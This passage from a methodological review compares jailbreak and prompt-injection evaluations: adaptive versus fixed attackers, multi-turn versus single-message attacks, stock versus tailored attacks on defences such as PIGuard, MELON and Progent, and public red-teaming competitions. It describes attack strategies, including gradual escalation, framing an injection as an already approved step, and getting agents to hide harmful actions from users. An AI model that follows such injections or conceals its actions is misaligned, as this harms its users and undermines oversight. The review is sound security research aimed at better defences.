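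There is more direct evidence that the attacker model matters. With history, Opus 4.6 won 11 of 18 runs and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18 on the same scenarios and targets. This difference would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.005), but the comparison was unplanned.

Studies of coding, where models also have to learn from failed attempts, give similar results for small models. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems by starting again than by repairing their own failed programs, and at 7 billion parameters there was no clear difference. Real error feedback did no better than a placebo. General ability may not be enough for a model to benefit from iterating, though. *CUDABeaver* (2026) gave models five calls to fix faulty graphics-processor code. Four of seven models did better by iterating than by repeated sampling, but GPT-5.4 did 5.6 points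 worse.

A better attack method might also succeed more often with few queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an adaptive attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing attack broke 2. Changing the existing attack's number of turns did not seem to help. With so few successes, the difference between the two attacks could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.28).

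Finally, the control arms may have differed in variety. The Gemini control used separate drafts that often worked, while Jain and colleagues' blind attackers may have sent near-copies of an opening that rarely worked. The replays are weak evidence that variety alone would not have closed the gap. Sequences that had beaten another model succeeded in only 3% of replays against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4, the two targets in the history test, but many of these sequences came from other scenarios. An arm in which the attacker sees only its own earlier messages would test this explanation.

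## Conversations compared with single messages

In most of those experiments, the attacker started a new session for every attempt. Within a conversation, an attacker can also split the request over several turns, so that no single message looks forbidden and the target's answers lead up to the last step. A fixed script can do this without reading the replies. Adapting later turns to the replies is a separate technique, and an attacker can use either alone.

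For the shop's assistant, four arms would separate the two effects.

| | Messages settled beforehand | Messages changed after each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session each time | Fixed list | Adaptive across fresh attempts |
| One continuing conversation | Fixed multi-turn script | Adaptive across turns |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of continuing a conversation, and comparing the columns shows the effect of reading the replies. Studies that report a large advantage for conversations often compare an adaptive conversation with one message sent once, so the attacker in the conversation can build on earlier messages, read the replies, and make more calls to the target.

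Some studies of conversations, such as *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), have used human attackers. In the experiments below, a language model plays the attacker instead, which makes controlled comparisons much easier to run.

### Large gains with unequal calls

In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) used the model Grok-3-mini to disguise harmful requests and, after each refusal, to write a follow-up in the same conversation. They report success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five.

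The single-turn attacker sent one message, while the conversational attacker could send up to five and stopped at its first success. If each of five separate messages had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than the conversation did. In practice, separate messages would succeed less often than that because some requests are harder than others. But the test had no arm that sent five separate messages, so it can't show that the conversation helped.

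In a later paper with the same title, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) report 95% success within six turns against Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 24% over a single turn. That implies a single-turn success rate of about 71% if they mean percentage points, or 77% if they mean a relative gain. Either way, single messages succeeded about twice as often as in the earlier paper, while the success rate for conversations rose by only nine points. The two papers used different requests and scoring rules, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an attacker with a strong opening message has less to gain from later turns.

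Of the components tested, the human-written example attacks in the attacker's instructions mattered most, and they were also in place before the conversation began. Removing them lowered the success rate from 95% to 78%. Removing the store of techniques that had worked earlier lowered it to 89%, and fixing the attacker's temperature lowered it to 88%. With 100 requests per test, chance could explain either of the two smaller drops.

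The later paper's scoring rule is also lenient. A judge model rates each reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is (C) and how specific it is (L), and sets R to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The attack succeeds if

(C + L + 5(1 − R)) / 15 > 0.5.

A reply that is not a refusal therefore passes with ratings of 1 and 2, and even a refusal passes if the judge rates it 4 on both qualities. A six-turn conversation allows up to six chances for such a reply.

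*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 644 malicious tasks with five kinds of multi-turn attack. In one kind, task injection, the attacker plants text in several of the places an agent reads, using harmless-looking intermediate steps to connect the user's task to the attacker's. Success against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% after five. The 0% is therefore not the result for a single message.

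For that comparison, Jiang and colleagues used a stock injection telling the agent to put the malicious task first.

| Agent's model | Gain from the multi-turn attack | Multi-turn task injection | One stock injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 36.1 points | 86.8% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.4 points | 21.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 points | 79.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 11.2 points | 93.1% | 81.9% |
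| Gemini-3 | 2.1 points | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude-4.5 | None | 0% | 0% |

These arms did not have equal numbers of calls either. The multi-turn attack also used one model to plan the attack and judge its progress, and another to write and revise the text. Its lead could come from better wording, extra turns or feedback. Jiang and colleagues report no arm in which an attacker revises a single injection with the same number of calls.

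They also conclude that the number of turns matters more than the number of optimisation steps, in which the attacker revises its text. Success rose steeply as they allowed more turns and more gradually as they allowed more steps. But the curve for turns starts from no attack, so its rise includes everything a single injection could achieve. An extra turn also gives the agent another piece of text, while an extra step only improves text the attacker was already going to use. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attacker with a limited number of calls should use them for more turns.

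### One message can be enough

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of extra turns. Its attacker has no tools and tries to persuade a larger model to use its own tools for a forbidden purpose. The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, once with a single turn and once with up to three. A program checked whether the target had made the forbidden tool calls, so the main result did not depend on a judge's opinion.

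During training, success on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% for the single-turn attacker and 77.4% for the three-turn attacker. The single-turn attacker could write longer messages, but both attackers settled on short commands of about 70 tokens instead of gradual persuasion. Nellessen and Kachman had expected the attacker to learn elaborate social engineering.

The budgets were unequal here too. The three-turn attacker could send up to three times as many messages as the single-message attacker, but it scored only about four points higher. Both scores are the highest points of individual training runs, so a gap this small could easily be due to luck, and it does not prove that the two attackers were equally good.

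Training raised the attacker's success rate much more than extra turns did. Nellessen and Kachman's main test used 41 tasks that the attacker had not seen in training, which they had picked because the untrained model nearly always failed on them. The trained attacker succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. The trained attacker had therefore received much of its feedback before the test.

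The result may not hold for other targets. The single-turn attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3% of the time against GPT-5 Nano, and never against Claude 3 Haiku. Nellessen and Kachman did not try the three-turn attacker on these models, so a conversation might have worked where the short command failed.

### Similar numbers of calls

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of attacks. Each attack ran once per request. Conversations could last up to five turns, and the researchers adjusted the single-message attacks to make roughly as many calls to the target. Single-message attacks such as PAIR still adapted to the target's replies, but the target saw each message without the earlier ones. The table gives the average success rate over three sets of harmful requests.

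| Attack | Form | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single messages | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single messages | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Small attacker before training | Conversation | 43.0% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| The same attacker after training (TRACE) | Conversation | 90.9% | 82.6% | 81.3% |

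Averaged over the three targets, the best single-message attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 40.9% of the time, and the best conversational attack that needed no training, X-Teaming, succeeded 38.4% of the time. Results differed widely between targets. AutoDAN-Turbo beat all the untrained conversational attacks on Qwen and Llama, but barely worked on gpt-oss-20b, where ActorAttack succeeded about a third of the time.

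PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo used a 7-billion-parameter attacker model, while ActorAttack and Crescendo used GPT-4o. This difference could explain part of ActorAttack's lead on gpt-oss-20b, but probably not all of the advantage of conversations there, because the untrained 3-billion-parameter attacker succeeded 20.8% of the time in conversation, five times as often as PAIR.

Which attack scored highest overall also depended on the judge. When He and colleagues rescored the attacks with Llama Guard 4, the best single-message attack and the best untrained conversational attack tied at 43.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the conversational attack led 41.2% to 36.3%.

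As in Nellessen and Kachman's experiment, training made the largest difference. It raised the small attacker's average success in conversation from 29.0% to 85.0%. No single-message attacker had the same training against these targets, so the table can't show how much of TRACE's success required a conversation.

Two 2025 papers cited by He and colleagues also question the value of extra turns. *M2S* found that testers can often compress a multi-turn jailbreak into a single prompt without making it less effective. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* argues that conversations made up of direct requests often achieve little more than repeated single messages.

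### Taking conversational attacks apart

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, asked why some conversational attacks do better than others. They divided each attack into five modules: the judge, the general strategy, the part that writes messages, the part that revises failed messages, and the part that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. This let them give every attack the same limits and then swap one module at a time.

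The first test ran five attacks with their original settings, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target and using each attack's own judge. The second test allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, common rules | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
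| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the original ranking changed. Crescendo rose from fourth to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5, and it also came first on two Llama models. Foot-in-the-Door fell mainly because of the change in judging. On GPT-4o, it lost 7.5 points when Zhang and colleagues reduced only its budget, and 69.2 points when they changed only the judging. ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget (34.0 points) than from the stricter judging (21.4 points).

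The stricter scores may understate what some of these attacks could do. An attack with a lenient judge stops as soon as that judge accepts a reply, even if a few more turns would have produced something that all three judges accepted. A fairer test would give every attack the same judge during the conversation.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's modules with those of other attacks, changing the message-writing module made the most difference. Revision and the retry rules had smaller effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages beforehand. Under the common rules, Crescendo and X-Teaming ranked in the top two on all four targets.

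This ranking is indirect evidence that reading replies helps, because the message writers also differ in their instructions and strategies, and the three attacks that plan ahead still use replies to decide when to retry or revise a message. A cleaner test would run Crescendo's message writer twice with the same instructions, hiding the replies in one run. *MT-JailBench* also has no single-message arm, so it can't show whether using a conversation helped any of the five attacks.

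### Fixed scripts against attackers that read replies

*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 conversational attacks. Some follow a fixed escalation plan, some adjust the plan by searching for higher scores, and some use a language model to analyze refusals and write a new plan. A fixed plan is easy to reproduce, but it can't recover when the target resists. Adjusting the plan takes more queries and gives less predictable results.

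Carefully staged attacks tend to be longer, so earlier studies could not separate the effect of staging from that of length. In controlled experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the request across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. This is evidence that splitting a request has its own effect. However, a fixed script can be just as well organised, so the finding does not show that reading the target's replies helps. The researchers suggest that fixed escalation may be enough against some targets, while adaptive escalation may help more against others.

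Feng and colleagues compared static and interactive attackers more directly. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing static attack succeeded 54.8% of the time with seven turns, and the best existing interactive attack succeeded 43.8% of the time with an average of 3.7 turns. Their own attacker, SEMA-Auto, which reads the replies and decides when to stop, succeeded 76.0% of the time with an average of 3.0 turns.

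The static attack's 11-point lead over the older interactive one depends on counting whole conversations. An interactive attacker could hold nearly two conversations of 3.7 turns in the static attacker's seven turns. If two conversations were independent, at least one would succeed up to 68% of the time, though the figure would be lower if the same requests tended to fail twice. The interactive attack might therefore have done better with an equal number of target calls.

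Interactive attacks have drawbacks that a count of turns leaves out. Most need a judge to read every reply during the conversation. Feng and colleagues found that a small judge often applies a different standard from the final one, while a large judge is expensive. Stopping as soon as the judge approves a reply also favours replies approved by mistake, particularly if the same judge gives the final score. A static attack avoids these problems, but it keeps sending messages after it succeeds, which may push the target back towards refusing.

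SEMA-Auto needs no extra judge at test time because its attacker has learned when to stop. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker soon learned either to stop after one message every time or never to stop. Feng and colleagues fixed this by labelling the correct decision after each reply and training the attacker on those labels separately. SEMA-Auto's lead therefore reflects both this training and the ability to read replies, and the comparison does not measure their separate effects.

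Replies can also mislead an attacker that reads them. He and colleagues found that in failed conversations, the attacker often responded to refusals and safety warnings by drifting towards harmless requests, which a fixed script can't do. Their training method reduced this drift. They also note that Feng and colleagues' earlier static attacker reportedly succeeded 39% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 82% for TRACE, with the same judge and five-turn limit. He and colleagues treat the 39% only as a point of reference because it comes from a separate paper.

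### What the target remembers

Part of the effect of a conversation must come from what the target remembers, because an attacker could read every reply and still start a fresh session each time. He et al. tested this by removing one earlier exchange at a time from finished conversations and asking the target to answer the same last message again. Removing an exchange from a successful conversation made the attack fail in 47.1% of cases, while removing one from a failed conversation made it succeed in 5.9%.

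Earlier exchanges therefore often helped the attacker and only occasionally hindered them. The first figure may overstate their help, because the attacker wrote the last message for the full conversation, and it may have made little sense with part of that conversation missing. He and colleagues also replaced each missing exchange with a note, which could have affected the answer. They describe the method as an approximation.

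Successful attackers usually escalated gradually. A classifier rated 78% of the first messages in successful conversations with Qwen2.5-7B as safe and 80% of the fifth messages as unsafe. For gpt-oss-20b, it rated 87% of first messages as safe and only 46% of fifth messages as unsafe, so successful attackers of that model were more cautious throughout.

Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. The difficulty of recovering from a refusal may help explain why Jain and colleagues' attackers did worse when the target remembered their earlier attempts. Each attempt tried to succeed outright, so the target's memory probably filled with failed attempts instead of the harmless answers that build up in a gradual conversation.

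Russinovich and colleagues avoided this drawback by manually removing refused messages from the conversation. In tests by He and colleagues, Crescendo could do this once per conversation, and Zhang and colleagues allowed three retries per turn. Whether a real attacker could do the same depends on the application. If customers of the online shop can't edit or delete a message after sending it, the attacker in a test of its assistant shouldn't be able to either.

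## Tests of defences with stock attacks and with tailored ones

In most of the experiments so far, the target had little protection beyond its own training. Many applications add a defence, such as a filter that inspects incoming text. Researchers often test a new defence with stock attacks, which are published prompts or templates older than the defence. When other teams repeated such tests with attacks tailored to the defence, the model or the task, most of the defences did much worse.

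### The precedent from image classifiers

Tests with standard attacks also made defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, look stronger than they were. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many of these defences worked only by hiding the gradient, which standard attacks use to improve the alteration. Most of these defences failed once the attackers estimated the gradient in another way. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen others whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

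Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, argue that researchers testing language models have neglected this lesson. They add that automatic attacks need little computation and work far better than people against image classifiers, but are slow against language models, where skilled people often beat them. With its original settings, for example, GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise 20 tokens.

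### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four filter text with a separate detector, and two check for a secret signal that an injection would disturb. In the designers' own tests, attacks on most of these defences had near-zero success rates. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and exceeded 90% success against most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

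The attackers could make many attempts, and their access to the target varied. In the search attack, a language model wrote eight candidates at a time after reading a selection of earlier attempts, their scores and the agent's output, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample, and training adjusted its weights between sessions. Its score usually depended on the probabilities the target gave to the desired words, which outsiders often cannot see. A gradient attack, used on one defence, needed full access to the model.

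The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares it with the benchmark's stock template for two of the models.

| Defence | Model | Stock template | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
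| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard (a detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

In the rows without a defence, the stock template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so its failure against a defended GPT-5 Mini is no evidence that the defence works. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the same undefended model. Much of the rise in success from stock to search therefore comes from using a stronger attack on the model, and would occur even with no defence to adapt to.

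The search column shows more clearly what each defence adds. PIGuard lowered the success rate by 29 points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini but lowered the rate by 28 points on GPT-5 Mini. That second result seems inconsistent with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. However, they ran only one search per scenario and believe that results vary a lot between runs.

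The medians in the last column leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so the share of all scenarios broken by the median query is half the success rate. On undefended Gemini, the search broke about half of the scenarios within 13 queries, or two batches of candidates, and by then the attacker had seen few replies. On GPT-5 Mini with MELON, it broke about 35% within 110 queries. A test that stopped after 25 queries would have missed more than half of the successes on GPT-5 Mini with any of these defences, but it would have shown quite clearly that Gemini was vulnerable with Spotlighting or MELON.

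### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, but this compares many people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be present, so their success did not depend on studying its design.

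A defence that eventually fails can still make a large difference over a few attempts. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If submissions were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have an 83% chance of at least one success without MELON and a 6% chance with it. However, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the detector PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because participants had practised on the undefended version.

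### What the tailored attacks do not isolate

The design is well suited to showing that a low success rate for stock attacks does not establish robustness. One successful attack refutes a claim that a defence stops all attacks, whatever resources the attacker used. Nasr and colleagues state that they were not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break.

The same design cannot show why the tailored attacks did better, because they differed from the stock attacks in several ways. They used feedback, made more attempts, used more computation, sometimes drew on knowledge of the defence, and were chosen to suit it. Nasr and colleagues did not run a control that made the same 800 queries without using the results of earlier ones.

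Their training run against Data Sentinel, one of the secret-signal defences, suggests that feedback mattered. At first the defence stopped every simple prompt. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, and its score rose quickly as it refined them. A test that ended before those partial successes would have shown no progress. But the attacker also had information about how the defence worked, so its success did not come from feedback alone.

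Geng and colleagues' results mix the same factors. Their attack, as they describe it, first rewrites the injection using ten prepared strategies and uses feedback only if all of those fail. It succeeded 86% of the time against PISanitizer, which removes suspected injections from the text, while a stock attack succeeded 4% of the time. The 86% figure covers both stages, so some or even most of those successes may have come before the attacker used any feedback.

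*AutoDojo* (2026) varies the budget and the feedback separately. Its attacker succeeded 26.0% of the time with two rounds of optimisation and 30.8% with twelve, so two rounds achieved most of what twelve did. The success rate on banking and Slack tasks stopped rising by the sixth round, while most successes on travel tasks came after that round.

In another version, the attacker also learned why each injection had failed and how the defence worked. Once it knew that the defence was filtering its injections, it tended to write ones that could pass the filter but were worse at getting the agent to act. An injection has to do both, so more information about one obstacle can make an attacker neglect the other.

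### Fair cases and unfair ones

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On average, the adaptive attack's success rate was higher by 20.1 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and 11.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, or 15.8 points overall.

This gap is only a rough measure of the effect of adaptation. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked because at least one of six simple templates already worked on them without a defence. Taking the best of six adaptive attacks on so few cases also favours lucky results.

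The average over all attacks of each type is more informative because it can be compared with the undefended model's result on the same cases. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Average static ASR (420 cases) | Average adaptive ASR (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 17.1% | 16.3% |
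| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA (the paper's own defence) | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Without a defence, the adaptive attacks did no better on average than the static ones, even though their cases were easier. PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but gave no protection against the adaptive ones. Prompt Sandwiching cut the success rates of both kinds of attack by about half. The same contrast appears on Llama-3.1-8B. A stock test can therefore rank defences in the wrong order, scoring a detector that recognises familiar wording far above a defence that gives more protection against new wording.

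A simple template had already worked on each of the 40 cases selected for the test, and the target ran at a temperature of zero, so its replies should have been repeatable. An attacker who tried the six templates in turn should therefore have broken every undefended case within six attempts. The best adaptive attack broke 57.5% of them, with up to 200 queries per case. Selecting the cases this way gives the templates an unfair advantage, but the result shows that an adaptive attacker can miss an easy success that a short fixed list would find. The attacker models' small size, between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, may partly explain this.

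RETA trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using varied attacks that another model generates. Successful attacks needed a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. The researchers take this as a sign that RETA makes attackers search further. But an iteration means something different in each attack, and the median counts only successes. The success rates imply seven successes against RETA, out of 240 combinations of attack and case, and 30 against MetaSecAlign. Three of the seven came from the attack with the 200-query budget, so RETA's higher median may partly reflect which attacks succeeded.

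### Attacks prepared in advance

Some tailored attacks use no feedback during the final test, such as those that raised the success rate from 11% to 81% in CAISI's agent-hijacking tests. The red team developed them only in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, where the agent handles email, calendars and files, but they also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments. An attacker who practises on the right model may therefore need to know little about the particular application.

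The new attack's success rate was 70 percentage points higher than the old one's. In CAISI's other test, repeating prepared injections 25 times raised the success rate by 23 points. The tests used different tasks, and the repeated injections had less room to improve, so the figures do not show that new wording always helps more than repetition.

Tailoring can be much simpler than this. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), researchers changed no more than 20% of the text in two injections, replacing generic phrases with ones that suited the website. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 for one injection and from 14 to 35 for the other. The researchers had picked the two most effective prompts, and they warn that the sample is small. Even so, a fixed attack that mentions the user's task is a fairer baseline than a generic one.

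In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied where automated optimisation succeeds and fails against agents by adapting two jailbreak methods, GCG and TAP, to 80 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks in AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, although only GCG could use the model's gradients.

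An attack on an agent has to make it call the right tool with the right arguments. This is harder to optimise for than a harmful sentence, because a tool call is long and one wrong character can break it. Hofer and colleagues instead used GCG to optimise for a sentence in which the agent agrees to the injected task. This worked better than optimising for the tool call itself, but GCG's search was still unstable with the computation they had available. With TAP, a safety-trained attacker model sometimes refused to write the injections.

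Injections optimised over a set of tasks also worked on new tasks and in new domains, much as CAISI found, but they did not carry over from small open models to GPT-5. Attacking GPT-5 directly with TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, or in 30% of cases when a success in any of four independent attempts counted. Those two figures cannot describe the same attempts, because four attempts with an average success rate of 5% could break at most 20% of cases. They may come from different versions of the attack. Either way, an attacker who cannot query GPT-5 would be at a serious disadvantage, and a fixed list of injections built on another model would be a poor test of GPT-5.

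### When the defence limits what the agent can do

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke sets fixed limits on the agent's actions. They left out systems that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because an injection could not succeed against these in most of their scenarios. (They add that such systems suit only some tasks.) The high success rates of their attacks are therefore weak evidence about defences that restrict actions.

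Progent, one such defence, uses a program to check each tool call against a list of permitted actions and block anything else, whatever the agent has read. Its weak point is that a language model writes the list and can widen it after seeing the results of earlier tool calls. The Progent paper tests attacks on this model and reports success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the list. They wrote one injection that presented the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, to try to get the model to add it to the list.

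| Tasks | No defence, stock attack | Progent, stock attack | Progent, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The defence-aware attack did slightly worse on average than the stock one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the injection less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They could have checked this by trying the same injection on the undefended agent, but they did not. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

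This attack is not strictly adaptive, because it used no feedback. The study is also small, with eight user tasks in each group, and the stock attack never worked on the Workspace tasks, so they cannot show any benefit from Progent. The researchers ran everything three times and got similar results, but repeating the same tasks at a temperature of zero is weak evidence of how other tasks would turn out. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

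In this test, Progent reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the protection may come from the agent doing less. Narisetty and colleagues would next try an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the list already permits.

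## Public competitions and developers' tests before release

Many of the studies described so far used small open models or a few dozen scenarios. Public competitions and AI developers' own tests are often much larger and use commercial models, and in competitions skilled people write the attacks. But competition organisers do not randomly assign participants to adaptive or fixed methods, and participants choose how much effort to make. A competition can therefore show that a model is vulnerable without showing which method works best.

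### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Each scenario began partway through an agent's task, just as the agent was about to read something the participant controlled, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to get the agent to hide the action from its user. In one scenario, the goal was to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Real attackers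 seldom know this much. But the agent took only one turn, so participants could adapt only between attempts.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only about 60 of 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 320 attempts per scenario, far more than a short-horizon test allows.

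The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. However, most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. The organisers also hid the models' names. The large differences between models therefore probably reflect the models themselves, although the exact rates depend on which participants attacked which models.

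Successes on every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with steeper stretches on a few. Steady improvement with practice should instead have raised the success rate per attempt. This doesn't rule out a benefit from feedback, because new scenarios arrived partway through and participants may have moved on from scenarios they had already won. The rates also don't measure the effect of repeating an attack, because the organisers removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario before calculating them.

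Some successful attacks involved little adaptation. One participant found a template that presents the conversation as a simulation, and used it with small changes in 63 of the successful attacks the organisers later collected. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Finding the template may have taken a lot of feedback, but after that it was close to a fixed attack.

### Replaying the winning attacks

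After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against the same 13 models and two others. The participants had adapted each attack to the model they were attacking, but a replay like this is a fixed test because the saved text can't change when a new target refuses it.

The saved attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Nova 1 Premier, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model by a wide margin in the live competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier did worse in the replay. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

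These averages include attacks that had originally beaten the same model. At least half of the 44 saved attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on it again, accounting for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. Attacks that had beaten other models therefore succeeded against Opus 4.5 less than 2% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' replays, most attacks also worked again on the original target, and few worked on the others.

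The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model, transferred well to the other models, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that can overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses.

At least two other explanations are possible. Participants could reuse a method from one model on another, so some attacks on Opus 4.5 may already have worked on other models. The saved attacks on Opus 4.5 also all come from the minority of scenarios in which it failed, and those scenarios may be easy for attackers to win against any model. Comparing attacks from the same scenarios would show how much this matters.

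As in CAISI's tests, old attacks made a new model look more secure than it was. When Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed the competition's attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, none worked, although the judge wrongly marked one as a success. In a copy of the competition, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote new attacks with access to GPT-5.6 and succeeded just under 4% of the time. The two tests used different attackers, so the difference in success rates does not measure how much feedback helps an attacker.

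Stock jailbreak templates do about as badly on current models. In an outside test of frontier models, with roughly 50,000 attempts against each, AI4I (2026) found that static disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Almost all the successes came from using an attacker model to write the prompts and revise them after refusals, and these successes usually came within one or two revisions.

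### Automated and manual attackers

Crucible is a website where people try to defeat protected language models, for example by getting them to reveal a secret string. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made at 30 of its challenges over 400 days, and compared users who automated their attacks with users who typed them by hand.

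| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users' challenges solved | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Average attempts per session | 472.5 | 8.0 |
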